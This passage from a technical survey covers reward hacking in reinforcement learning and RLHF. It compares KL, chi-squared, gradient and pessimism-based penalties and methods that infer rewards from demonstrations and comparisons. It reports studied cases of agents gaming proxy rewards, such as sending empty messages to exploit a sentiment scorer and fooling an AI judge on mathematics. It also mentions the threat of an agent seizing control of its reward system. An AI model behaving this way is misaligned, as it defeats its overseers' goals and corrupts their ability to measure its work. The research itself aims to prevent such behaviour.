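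### Chi-squared or KL

The two divergences also treat rare behaviour differently. For a robot that always uses the laboratory, the penalties depend on how often the base policy did:

| Base policy's use of the laboratory | KL divergence | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 100 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1,000 |

The KL penalty barely triples while the behaviour becomes 10,000 times rarer. This is a problem if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality.

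For example, suppose such errors make the base policy's responses score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy raises the chance of a score above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. Its average score rises by about 20, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.00015. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, and its square root is about 10, half the gain.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models. One model's scores looked light-tailed on random tokens. The other's were ambiguous on random tokens but looked light-tailed on text written by a language model. They also searched for token sequences that the second model would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of responses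 would have raised the average score by 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for so much divergence. They think the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality probably fails in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators from Pan and colleagues' study, in RLHF, and in a small grid world. In the insulin simulator, they made the patient's health the true reward and used a proxy that emphasised cost, so an agent that harms the patient now counts as failing. For RLHF, they used a large reward model to represent people's true preferences and a small one as the proxy. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. The base policies in the three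 simulators were trained by behaviour cloning.

The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Each penalty uses the weight that worked best for it.

| | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
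| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy. Penalising visits worked better than penalising actions in all four environments where the two differ. The difference was clearest for insulin, where penalties on actions never improved on the clone. The chi-squared penalty on visits achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin, but only 11% in the epidemic, probably because the best strategy there was far from anything governments had tried and the penalty kept the agent near the base policy.

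These are best cases, because the researchers chose each weight using the true reward, which a designer can't normally do. In traffic, setting the chi-squared weight to a quarter of its best value gave a score of −54, almost as bad as no penalty. In the RLHF runs, a language model judged the trained models' responses against the base policy's. All five runs with the chi-squared penalty won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, while the range with KL was 12% to 54% because one run had hacked the reward.

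### When the base policy is only an imitation

So far the standard has been the base policy, but the designer trusts the staff, and the base policy is only a neural network's estimate of what they would do. Suppose the staff never enter the laboratory, but the base policy assigns entering a probability of 1%. A robot that enters 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the base policy and infinite divergence from the staff.

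Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that better imitation doesn't remove this gap. A careful imitator must assign some probability to actions its demonstrator would never take, because it hasn't seen enough demonstrations to rule them out. An agent optimising reward can seek out those actions.

The proof is for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might be producing the demonstrator's actions, and initially gives shorter programs higher probability. Once any event happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns close to the maximum reward while keeping its total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, below a fixed limit. The limit depends mainly on how many instructions it takes to describe the event and the reward function. It doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrator was,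 or directly on how many demonstrations there were.

Any program that fits the recordings can be made slightly longer so that it behaves the same way until a pallet blocks the corridor, then maximises reward. No pallet has ever blocked the corridor, so both programs fit the recordings equally well, and the imitator gives the longer one less weight only because of its length. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give the longer program about a millionth ($2^{-20}$) of the original's weight. The robot can then switch to maximising reward with a one-off increase of about 14 nats in its KL divergence from the imitator (nats are the units of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

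More recordings help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. This is worrying if getting nearly maximal reward requires doing something terrible, such as taking control of the system that assigns the reward. They assume this for the sake of argument and cite other work supporting it.

Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A small program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent's reward was that score. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

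With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These made empty replies likely, and an empty reply was scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early on to start this pattern. Continuing it then used almost none, since a language model assigns high probability to continued repetition. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was enough for only part of this silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, rated the untrained base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

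A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher in even one of 22,000 real conversations would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. Longer episodes with the same total divergence budget didn't weaken the effect, and the share of empty messages rose at 20 nats. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

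The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent learned to say nothing, a simple behaviour to which the base model did not assign a very low probability. But saying nothing is simple regardless of the reward, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the models they used were too weak to show the full failure.

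Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give the corridor 98%, 99% and 100% on an ordinary day. The imitator takes the corridor 98% of the time and asks a person for help most or all of the rest of the time. If the corridor is blocked, one model may give 100% to the outdoor route while another gives 100% to the laboratory route. Both routes then get zero, so the robot has to ask.

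As long as the true demonstrator is in the set, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues also show that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to build the imitator efficiently. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is good reason to think the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

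### Why the two results differ

The theorem in *Correlated Proxies* and Cohen and colleagues' theorem are both correct, although the first seems to show that a penalty can prevent reward hacking and the second seems to show that it can't. Both can hold because they make different assumptions about the base policy and what it has encountered.

Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the base policy's, and that baseline already includes the clone's occasional trips through the laboratory. They also assume a positive correlation, which limits how bad those trips can be. In the three-route example, the correlation is 0.55 if the laboratory is truly worth −12, but it falls to zero at −37, and the theorem doesn't apply at that value or below. An imitator that leaves a small probability on a catastrophe could easily break this assumption.

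The designer might not notice this. There is a 61% chance that none of 50 trips sampled from the base policy goes through the laboratory. In that case, the designer would estimate a correlation of 1, because the written and true rewards agree about the other two routes, and the formula for $\lambda$ would give no penalty.

The correlation also depends on the mix of situations. When the corridor is blocked and the clone is split between the other two routes, the written reward is higher for the laboratory and the true reward is higher for the outdoor path, so the correlation on those days is −1. A penalty can be well justified in the conditions where the designer measured the correlation but useless in a new situation, which is the case Cohen and colleagues' theorem describes.

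### Quantilizers

Another way to limit optimisation is to choose at random among good options. In 2016, Taylor proposed an agent that does this, called a quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's options by reward and keeps only the highest-ranked ones, up to a share $q$ of the total probability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines the quantilizer by dividing the base probability of each remaining option by $q$, with an adjustment for ties at the cut-off.

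The robot's base policy again takes the corridor on 90% of trips, the outdoor path on 9% and the laboratory route on 1%. The quantilizer takes the laboratory route on 2% of trips at $q=0.5$, on 10% at $q=0.1$, and on all of them at $q=0.01$. No option can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor, however wrong the reward is. The KL penalty has no such cap, since a large enough error in the reward can multiply an option's probability by any amount.

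*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely to be safe. It also raises the practical questions of where a trustworthy base distribution comes from and how to choose the level of risk. Reducing $q$ seems to improve performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. When a corridor is blocked, the quantilizer does no better than the KL penalty. If the clone gives the laboratory a probability of 50%, any $q$ of 0.5 or less sends the robot there every time.

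### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Staying close to a base policy also limits how much an agent can improve. Recent language models such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program checks the answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing it with a penalty on the gradient, which measures how sharply expected reward changes as training adjusts the network:

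$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the penalty's weight, not the discount factor. They argue that a hacked reward is often a narrow peak. For example, a model acting as judge may give full marks for a particular odd arrangement of brackets but not for anything similar. The penalty steers training towards broad plateaus, where they expect the reward to be more accurate.

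They tested this on small Qwen 2.5 models. The first column below shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model's responses beat reference responses, and the other columns show a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics.

| | Instruction following | Mathematics, program checks answers | Mathematics, small model judges answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
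| No penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the model learned to fool the judge and lost its ability to do the mathematics. The KL penalty prevented most of this, and the gradient penalty prevented even more. When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty gave no benefit, which is consistent with developers' decision to drop it in that setting.

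Another option is to keep the KL penalty but periodically reset the base policy to the current policy. In theory, training to the optimum $i$ times with resets in between has the same result as training once with $\beta/i$. Four rounds at $\beta=1$ would therefore take the delivery robot from 1% to 97% in the laboratory. But Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better in practice than lowering $\beta$, which they attribute to flatter peaks. On a summarisation task, resets raised one model's win rate from 62% to 78%, though another model's stayed at 82%.

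The gradient penalty can't correct a reward that is wrong over a wide area, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it might even favour such errors. The delivery robot's reward has this kind of error. The laboratory route reliably scores −2, and small changes to a policy that always takes that route hardly affect the return.

### Pessimism about the reward

The designer can also lower the reward wherever it is doubtful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this by training the reward model against an opponent that generates 64 responses and selects the one with the highest score. The reward model learns to lower that response's score relative to an ordinary one, while still predicting the human preferences in its data. Training can therefore remove only the high scores that the data don't support.

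They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries and measured how often a judge preferred them to human ones:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 193 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114 |

With the pessimistic model, the KL penalty made the summaries worse. The best policy was also very far from the base policy, so distance alone doesn't indicate reward hacking. However, 40.8% is hardly better than the ordinary method's 40.2%. The advantage was larger on a second task, completing film reviews positively (98.3% against 91.8%). Xu and colleagues prove that their method competes with any policy of the opponent's type that the preference data cover well, so this guarantee, like the others, depends on coverage.

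A milder approach keeps the KL penalty but applies it selectively. He et al. train image generators and penalise only the roughly 10% of images whose score is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. They found that this was enough to prevent reward hacking. Pessimism can also help without further training, when a system generates many responses and keeps the best one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism improves this choice in a deliberately simplified setting.

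Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for how pessimistic to be. If the designer has a probability distribution over rewards instead of one number, the agent should use

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

with the same $\beta$ as in the KL penalty. As $\beta$ becomes very large, this approaches the average reward, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the worst case. In between, it is roughly the average minus a deduction for uncertainty.

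This can change what the delivery robot does when the corridor is blocked. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to the three earlier explanations of why the staff used the corridor. The laboratory is worth −12 under one explanation and −2 under the other two. At $\beta=1$ the formula gives the laboratory a value of −10.9, compared with −7 for the outdoor path. If the clone splits evenly between the two routes, the robot enters the laboratory on 2% of such days, compared with over 99% under the ordinary KL penalty. At $\beta=10$ the laboratory's value rises to −6.5 and the robot enters it slightly more than half the time, so a stronger KL penalty can make the robot less cautious. The improvement also depends on someone having included "the laboratory is forbidden" among the possible explanations.

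## Rewards and demonstrations as evidence about an unstated goal

To be pessimistic about a reward, a robot needs a probability distribution over what the reward might be. The designer's written reward and the staff's demonstrations can both help to supply one if the robot treats them as evidence about the true reward, which it never observes, rather than as its objective.

### One likelihood for both sources

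To combine clues of different kinds, the robot has to work out how probable each clue would be under every possible true reward. Jeon and colleagues do this by treating every clue as a choice. A person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of things they could have done, and a function $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory of the robot. The probability of the choice is

$$p(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta R(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

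When a person gives a demonstration, the options are all the trips they could have shown, which gives the formula used earlier for the ten corridor trips. When they compare two trips, $\mathcal{C}$ contains only those two. When they switch the robot off, the options are switching it off, so that it stops on the spot, and leaving it on, so that it finishes the planned trip. A member of staff who stops the robot at the laboratory door therefore shows that they would rather it stood still than went in.

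Like a demonstration, a written reward is a choice, which the designer made from the rewards they might have written. It corresponds to the trajectories a robot follows after training on it. If the written reward and the demonstrations are independent given the true reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities under each candidate for the true reward and apply Bayes' rule.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A written reward worked in two training environments, but other rewards that worked equally well there led to bad behavior in two new ones. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison eliminated every reward that led to wrong behavior in any of the four environments. The researchers generated the human feedback from a known true reward, so the example doesn't show how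 well the method handles human error.

The assumed set of options may be wrong, since staff who had never heard of the laboratory route didn't have it in their $\mathcal{C}$. The trips may also not be independent. If all the staff learned their way around from the same map, ten trips provide little more evidence than one, but the formula counts all ten as separate evidence. In this formula, a wrong assumption about the staff causes more error with every recording, whereas in the weighted sum of imitation and reward, a thousand recordings had the same influence as ten.

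### What a written reward is evidence of

Inverse reward design supplies the likelihood for a written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers try out their rewards, and tend to settle on ones that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

$$p(\tilde R \mid R^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[R^*(\tau) \mid \tau \sim \pi_{\tilde R}]\big).$$

$\tilde R$ is the written reward, $R^*$ is the true reward, and $\pi_{\tilde R}$ is how an agent trained on $\tilde R$ behaves in the designer's environment.

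Suppose the designer wrote −1 per minute while thinking of a building with only a corridor and an outdoor path. In that building, the reward sends the robot along the corridor. A penalty for entering laboratories would have made no difference, since there were none, so the designer was equally likely to leave it out whether or not they minded robots in laboratories. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that the robot may enter the laboratory. But if the designer had this building in mind and watched the robot drive through the laboratory in training, the missing penalty would be good evidence that they didn't object.

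The agent therefore needs more than the reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what else the agent must know, including which rewards the designer could have written instead and how the agent behaves in the training environment. Designers seldom record this information.

Calculating the likelihood exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it means solving the task for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a shortcut. The agent solves the designer's environment using the written reward, treats the resulting trips as $\beta$ demonstrations, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them. It uses a larger $\beta$ when it assumes the designer is better at writing rewards. The written reward and the recordings can then both be used as demonstrations.

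A designer can also write a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that infers a common reward from all of them. In the earlier example, the laboratory penalty had to be above 2 on an ordinary day, above 5 with the corridor blocked and above 13 in snow. A designer who considered each case separately might write 3, 6 and 14. A robot that treated all three as evidence about a single penalty would infer that the penalty was probably above 13.

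### Acting on an uncertain reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a small grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map had only dirt and grass, so the designer never thought of penalising lava. About 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, inverse reward design reliably kept it off the lava, while a robot that followed the written reward literally could drive straight across it.

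In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and saw only 50 noisy measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of the measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

Inferring a distribution over rewards wasn't enough to produce this caution, because an agent that maximises expected reward behaves as if the average reward were certain. The robot therefore sampled possible rewards and chose the trajectory whose lowest score under any of them was highest. It can find this worst case for the whole trajectory or for each step separately. The second is more cautious, because a different reward can be the worst at each step.

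Worst-case planning can change its choice of route when the same number is subtracted from both routes' scores under one possible reward. With the corridor blocked, it sent the delivery robot outdoors because the laboratory scored −12 at worst and the outdoor path −7. Under the reward that allows the laboratory, the two routes scored −2 and −7. Subtracting 20 points from both makes those scores −22 and −27. The laboratory still scores 5 points higher under that reward, and no recording could reveal the change. But −22 and −27 are now the worst cases for the two routes, so the robot goes through the laboratory.

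*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to score everything relative to a baseline. If the outdoor path is the baseline, the laboratory is worth +5 or −5 no matter what constant is added, so the cautious robot goes outdoors again.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead measures uncertainty by how much several $Q$ networks disagree about an action and how much people's ratings of it vary. It assumes that the error in the reward is never large where this disagreement is small. This assumption fails for the delivery robot, because however many networks are trained on −1 per minute, they will all rate the route through the laboratory highest.

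A cautious robot would also avoid something good that it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers about such cases.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

With the corridor blocked, the robot could show someone two planned trips, one through the laboratory and one outdoors, and ask which is better. The ten corridor trips left three explanations about equally likely. The answer "outdoors" has a probability of 99.3% if the laboratory is forbidden and 0.7% under each of the other two explanations, so it would raise the probability that the laboratory is forbidden to about 99%. The robot would also no longer have to guess which options the person knew about, because it would have shown the person both.

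*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains why a full set of comparisons narrows down the possible rewards further than demonstrations can. A demonstration implies only that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as others from the same starting point, whereas a person can compare any two trajectories.

But each answer to a comparison supplies at most one bit of information, so learning from comparisons alone is slow. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations to estimate the reward roughly and comparisons to refine it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The demonstrations give a distribution over the weights, which serves as the prior for the comparisons. The program then repeatedly picks a pair of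 trajectories whose comparison should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible, asks the person which they prefer, and updates the distribution.

They tested this on a simulated car, a lunar lander and a robot arm. With one demonstration, ten questions gave an estimate as accurate as 30 questions alone for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm. Three demonstrations gave better estimates than one for the lander and, early on, for the car. For the arm, three were worse than one but still better than none. The arm was harder to control, so its demonstrations were poorer, and more of them made the program more confident in the wrong weights.

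Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal around an obstacle. Each used inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. In new layouts, participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better ($p = 0.02$). Inverse reinforcement learning had often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, and when the obstacle was closer to the robot, some robots trained this way didn't try to reach the goal. However, DemPref took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and participants didn't rate it as easier to use.

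Some of the questions were also hard to answer. The original selection rule favours pairs that the person is about equally likely to choose between, and two nearly identical trajectories satisfy that perfectly. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, which develops DemPref further, gives the example of asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Its new rule maximises the information gained about the weights $w$:

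$$I(q; w) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big].$$

Here $H(q)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the robot is about the answer $q$. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights, because the person may be guessing. With identical trajectories both terms are 1, so the gain is zero. The question about the blocked corridor has a gain of about 0.86 bits. In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm, participants found the new questions easier on all three tasks. The program can also stop asking once the best remaining question isn't worth the person's time.

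The same work proves that the robot should learn from its demonstrations before it asks questions, because it can then use them to choose what to ask. In simulations, this order was slightly but consistently better. When Jeon and colleagues let a program choose which kind of feedback to request, it similarly gained most from demonstrations at first and from comparisons later.

The robot can also look for aspects of the task that the demonstrations neglected. Merker and colleagues assume that features people care about vary little between demonstrations, while neglected ones vary widely. Their robot names the features it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that this leaves the work to the person, and refines the robot's estimate with comparisons instead. It also warns that what a robot learns about neglected features can be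 misleading as well as vague. Neither problem would be obvious in the delivery recordings. None of the ten trips enters the laboratory, so that feature doesn't vary, and the robot would conclude that the staff had taken care to avoid the laboratory even if they had never heard of it.

### When the two sources disagree

Suppose the designer did have this building in mind, laboratory included, and still wrote −1 per minute. By the short cut above, the written reward becomes $\beta$ imaginary trips through the laboratory, to set against ten real trips along the corridor. Let the robot consider two possible rewards, one with no laboratory penalty and one with a penalty of 10, and start with them equally likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives these odds:

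| Imaginary trips, $\beta$ | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | Forbidden, by 410,000 to 1 |
| 2 | Forbidden, by 150 to 1 |
| 3 | Allowed, by 18 to 1 |
| 4 | Allowed, by 50,000 to 1 |

Nobody could say whether this designer's skill should count as two imaginary trips or four, but the robot gives its conclusion a probability close to 1 in either case.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied this kind of conflict in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In one example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in to temptation. At least one source has led to a confident mistake, and the robot can't tell which. Under any candidate reward, either her statement or her behavior is very improbable, so the product of their probabilities is tiny. Bayes' rule then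 rescales these products to add up to 1, which can make the least improbable candidate look almost certain.

In another example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest one, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings were mostly cheap, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. A common way to combine two rewards is to add them.

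| Flight | What she said (−1, −9) | What she booked (−9, −1) | Sum (−10, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−70** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −100 |

The second flight scores highest under the sum, but the result doesn't show how uncertain that choice is. The sum values an hour at $1, while one source implies $9 and the other 11 cents. The first flight is best if an hour is worth less than 25 cents to Alice, the second if it is worth between 25 cents and $1.33, the third between $1.33 and $3, and the last above $3. Any of the four could be best given this evidence, so the assistant should ask her.

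Allowing for errors in the two sources doesn't necessarily help. One of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' baselines treats each source as the true weights plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable weights are then (−5, −5), even though both sources would have to be off by four standard deviations on both weights. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the second flight has about a 92% chance of being the best and the third about 8%. The first and last flights, the only two that are best under either source's weights, have a combined chance of about four in a million.

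### Mixing behaviour instead of weights

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain when its sources conflict, so that it keeps its options open and asks. They list four desiderata for the distribution over rewards:

1. Each source may be wrong about different features, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. In the flight example, these include (−1, −1) and (−9, −9).
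2. It should include all the trade-offs between those of the two sources, such as every value of an hour from 11 cents to $9.
3. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. In the strong form, this applies to each feature separately.
4. The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally probable, so that a source doesn't win because its numbers are larger.

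Their method, multitask inverse reward design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two rewards produce instead of their weights. To draw one reward from the distribution, it:

1. picks a random number $b$ between 0 and 1;
2. simulates a set of trajectories, each of which has a probability $b$ of coming from an agent that follows the first reward, and otherwise comes from one that follows the second;
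3. uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

Repeating this with new values of $b$ produces the distribution. For the delivery robot, the first reward could be the written one, and the second could be inferred from the ten recordings. Some simulated sets would contain mostly laboratory trips and lead to rewards without a penalty, while others would contain mostly corridor trips and lead to rewards with one. The robot would remain unsure about the laboratory, but none of these rewards would send it outdoors on an ordinary day, since neither source does.

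The first theorem about MIRD says that the average features of the resulting behaviour, such as minutes and laboratory visits, always lie between those of the two inputs. True return is a weighted sum of the features, so it must lie between the inputs' returns as well. This gives Theorem 2:

$$\min_{R \,\in\, \text{MIRD}} J_{\text{true}}(\pi_R) = \min\big(J_{\text{true}}(\pi_1),\, J_{\text{true}}(\pi_2)\big).$$

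The theorem guarantees that following any reward from the distribution is never worse than following the worse of the two inputs. This guarantee is weak if one input is bad. If the laboratory is truly worth −12, the robot could drive through it every time and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also covers only the environment in which MIRD simulated the trajectories, so it doesn't guarantee anything on a day when the corridor is blocked.

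MIRD doesn't solve the flight problem either. If the simulated agents always take their best flight, they take only the first and the last. Dollars and hours add up to 10 for both flights, so any mixture of the two also averages 10. The middle flights add up to 7 and 8, so no reward from MIRD can lead to them. A variant called MIRD-IF simulates agents for every combination of weights in the first desideratum, and the agent with weights (−1, −1) chooses the second flight.

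| Method | Covers separate mistakes | Covers trade-offs in between | Keeps what the sources agree on | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the weights | no | no | partly | no |
| Gaussian noise | yes | yes | no | no |
| MIRD | no | no | yes | yes |
| MIRD-IF | yes | yes | partly | yes |

"Covers" is a generous term for the Gaussian method, which left four chances in a million for the two flights that the sources recommended.

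### The cooking world

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a small grid-world kitchen. The agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps is reversible. To keep its options open, the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[\max\big(Q_R(s,\varnothing) - Q_R(s,a),\, 0\big)\big],$$

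where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The second term is how much the action would reduce what the agent could still achieve, averaged over the rewards it thinks possible.

In the first test, one reward gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough and then stopped, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour unused, because each reward might be wrong about the food it scored highest, in which case pasta would be best. When the two rewards' weights were added together, the agent made cake or toast.

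Whether the agent should make dough depends on how far the designer trusts the sources. Dough is useful progress if one source is right about what to cook, but making it may rule out the only acceptable meal if both could be partly wrong. A broader distribution over rewards is more likely to include the true one, but it may make waiting the agent's best choice. The researchers suggest MIRD for acting and MIRD-IF for greater robustness.

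In the second test, both sources rewarded cake, one with 1 point and the other with about 0.1. Every method baked a cake except the Gaussian one, which assigned a 22% probability to cakes being bad. In the third, one source gave toast 1 point and the other gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the weights always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at keeping both options open, although the agent sometimes did nothing because the inference step had given dough a negative reward.

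MIRD combines two reward functions, not a reward function and a set of demonstrations, though one of the rewards may be inferred from behaviour. In the second test, for example, the researchers inferred it from a cake that was already in the kitchen, since somebody had presumably wanted one. They suggest that an imitation policy could replace one of the rewards, but they didn't try it. They tested MIRD only in this toy world. The method needs rewards that are weighted sums of features, and it has to rerun inverse reinforcement learning for every reward it samples, which could be far too slow in a realistic environment.

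### Combining feedback at a larger scale

Recent methods use neural networks and more kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten environments such as walking robots and motorway driving. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and combined the models in an ensemble. They treated demonstrations as comparisons in which the expert's trajectory ranked above a random one. They generated all six kinds from the same true reward, with random noise in some tests, but real sources can also disagree systematically, as Alice's words and bookings do.

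Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) object in *MAVRL* to combining separately trained reward models, because the models may use different scales. They instead use demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together to train one network, which estimates the reward of each action and the uncertainty of that estimate. They model the supervisor as more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes accumulate. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, so the kinds don't have to be weighted by hand. In their benchmarks, combining the feedback worked better than using any single kind, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

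The training objective sums the log-likelihoods, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. A badly wrong model of one kind of feedback can therefore still make the network confident in a compromise that fits neither source. Baur and colleagues say it is important to understand when types of feedback conflict, and they propose using the network's uncertainty to detect this. But the objective doesn't broaden the distribution when the types conflict, whereas MIRD is designed to.

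A designer can make a cruder check by training a separate agent on each source and comparing their behavior before combining the sources. In the delivery building, one robot would drive through the laboratory and the other along the corridor, so the designer would notice the conflict before anyone left a pallet in the way.

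## A stated reward with constraints inferred from demonstrations

When the written reward and the recordings disagree, the designer may still be confident that the reward correctly favors fast deliveries and only leaves out some rules. If so, the obvious explanation for the staff giving up two points on every trip along the corridor is that a rule kept them out of the laboratory. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and uses the demonstrations to infer such rules as constraints, meaning states or actions that the agent must avoid whatever reward they would bring.

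### Finding the missing rule

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model, in which a trip's probability grows exponentially with its reward. A set of constraints $C$ removes some trips from the possibilities, so the probability of the demonstrations becomes

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\ \text{allowed by}\ C}\exp R(\tau),$$

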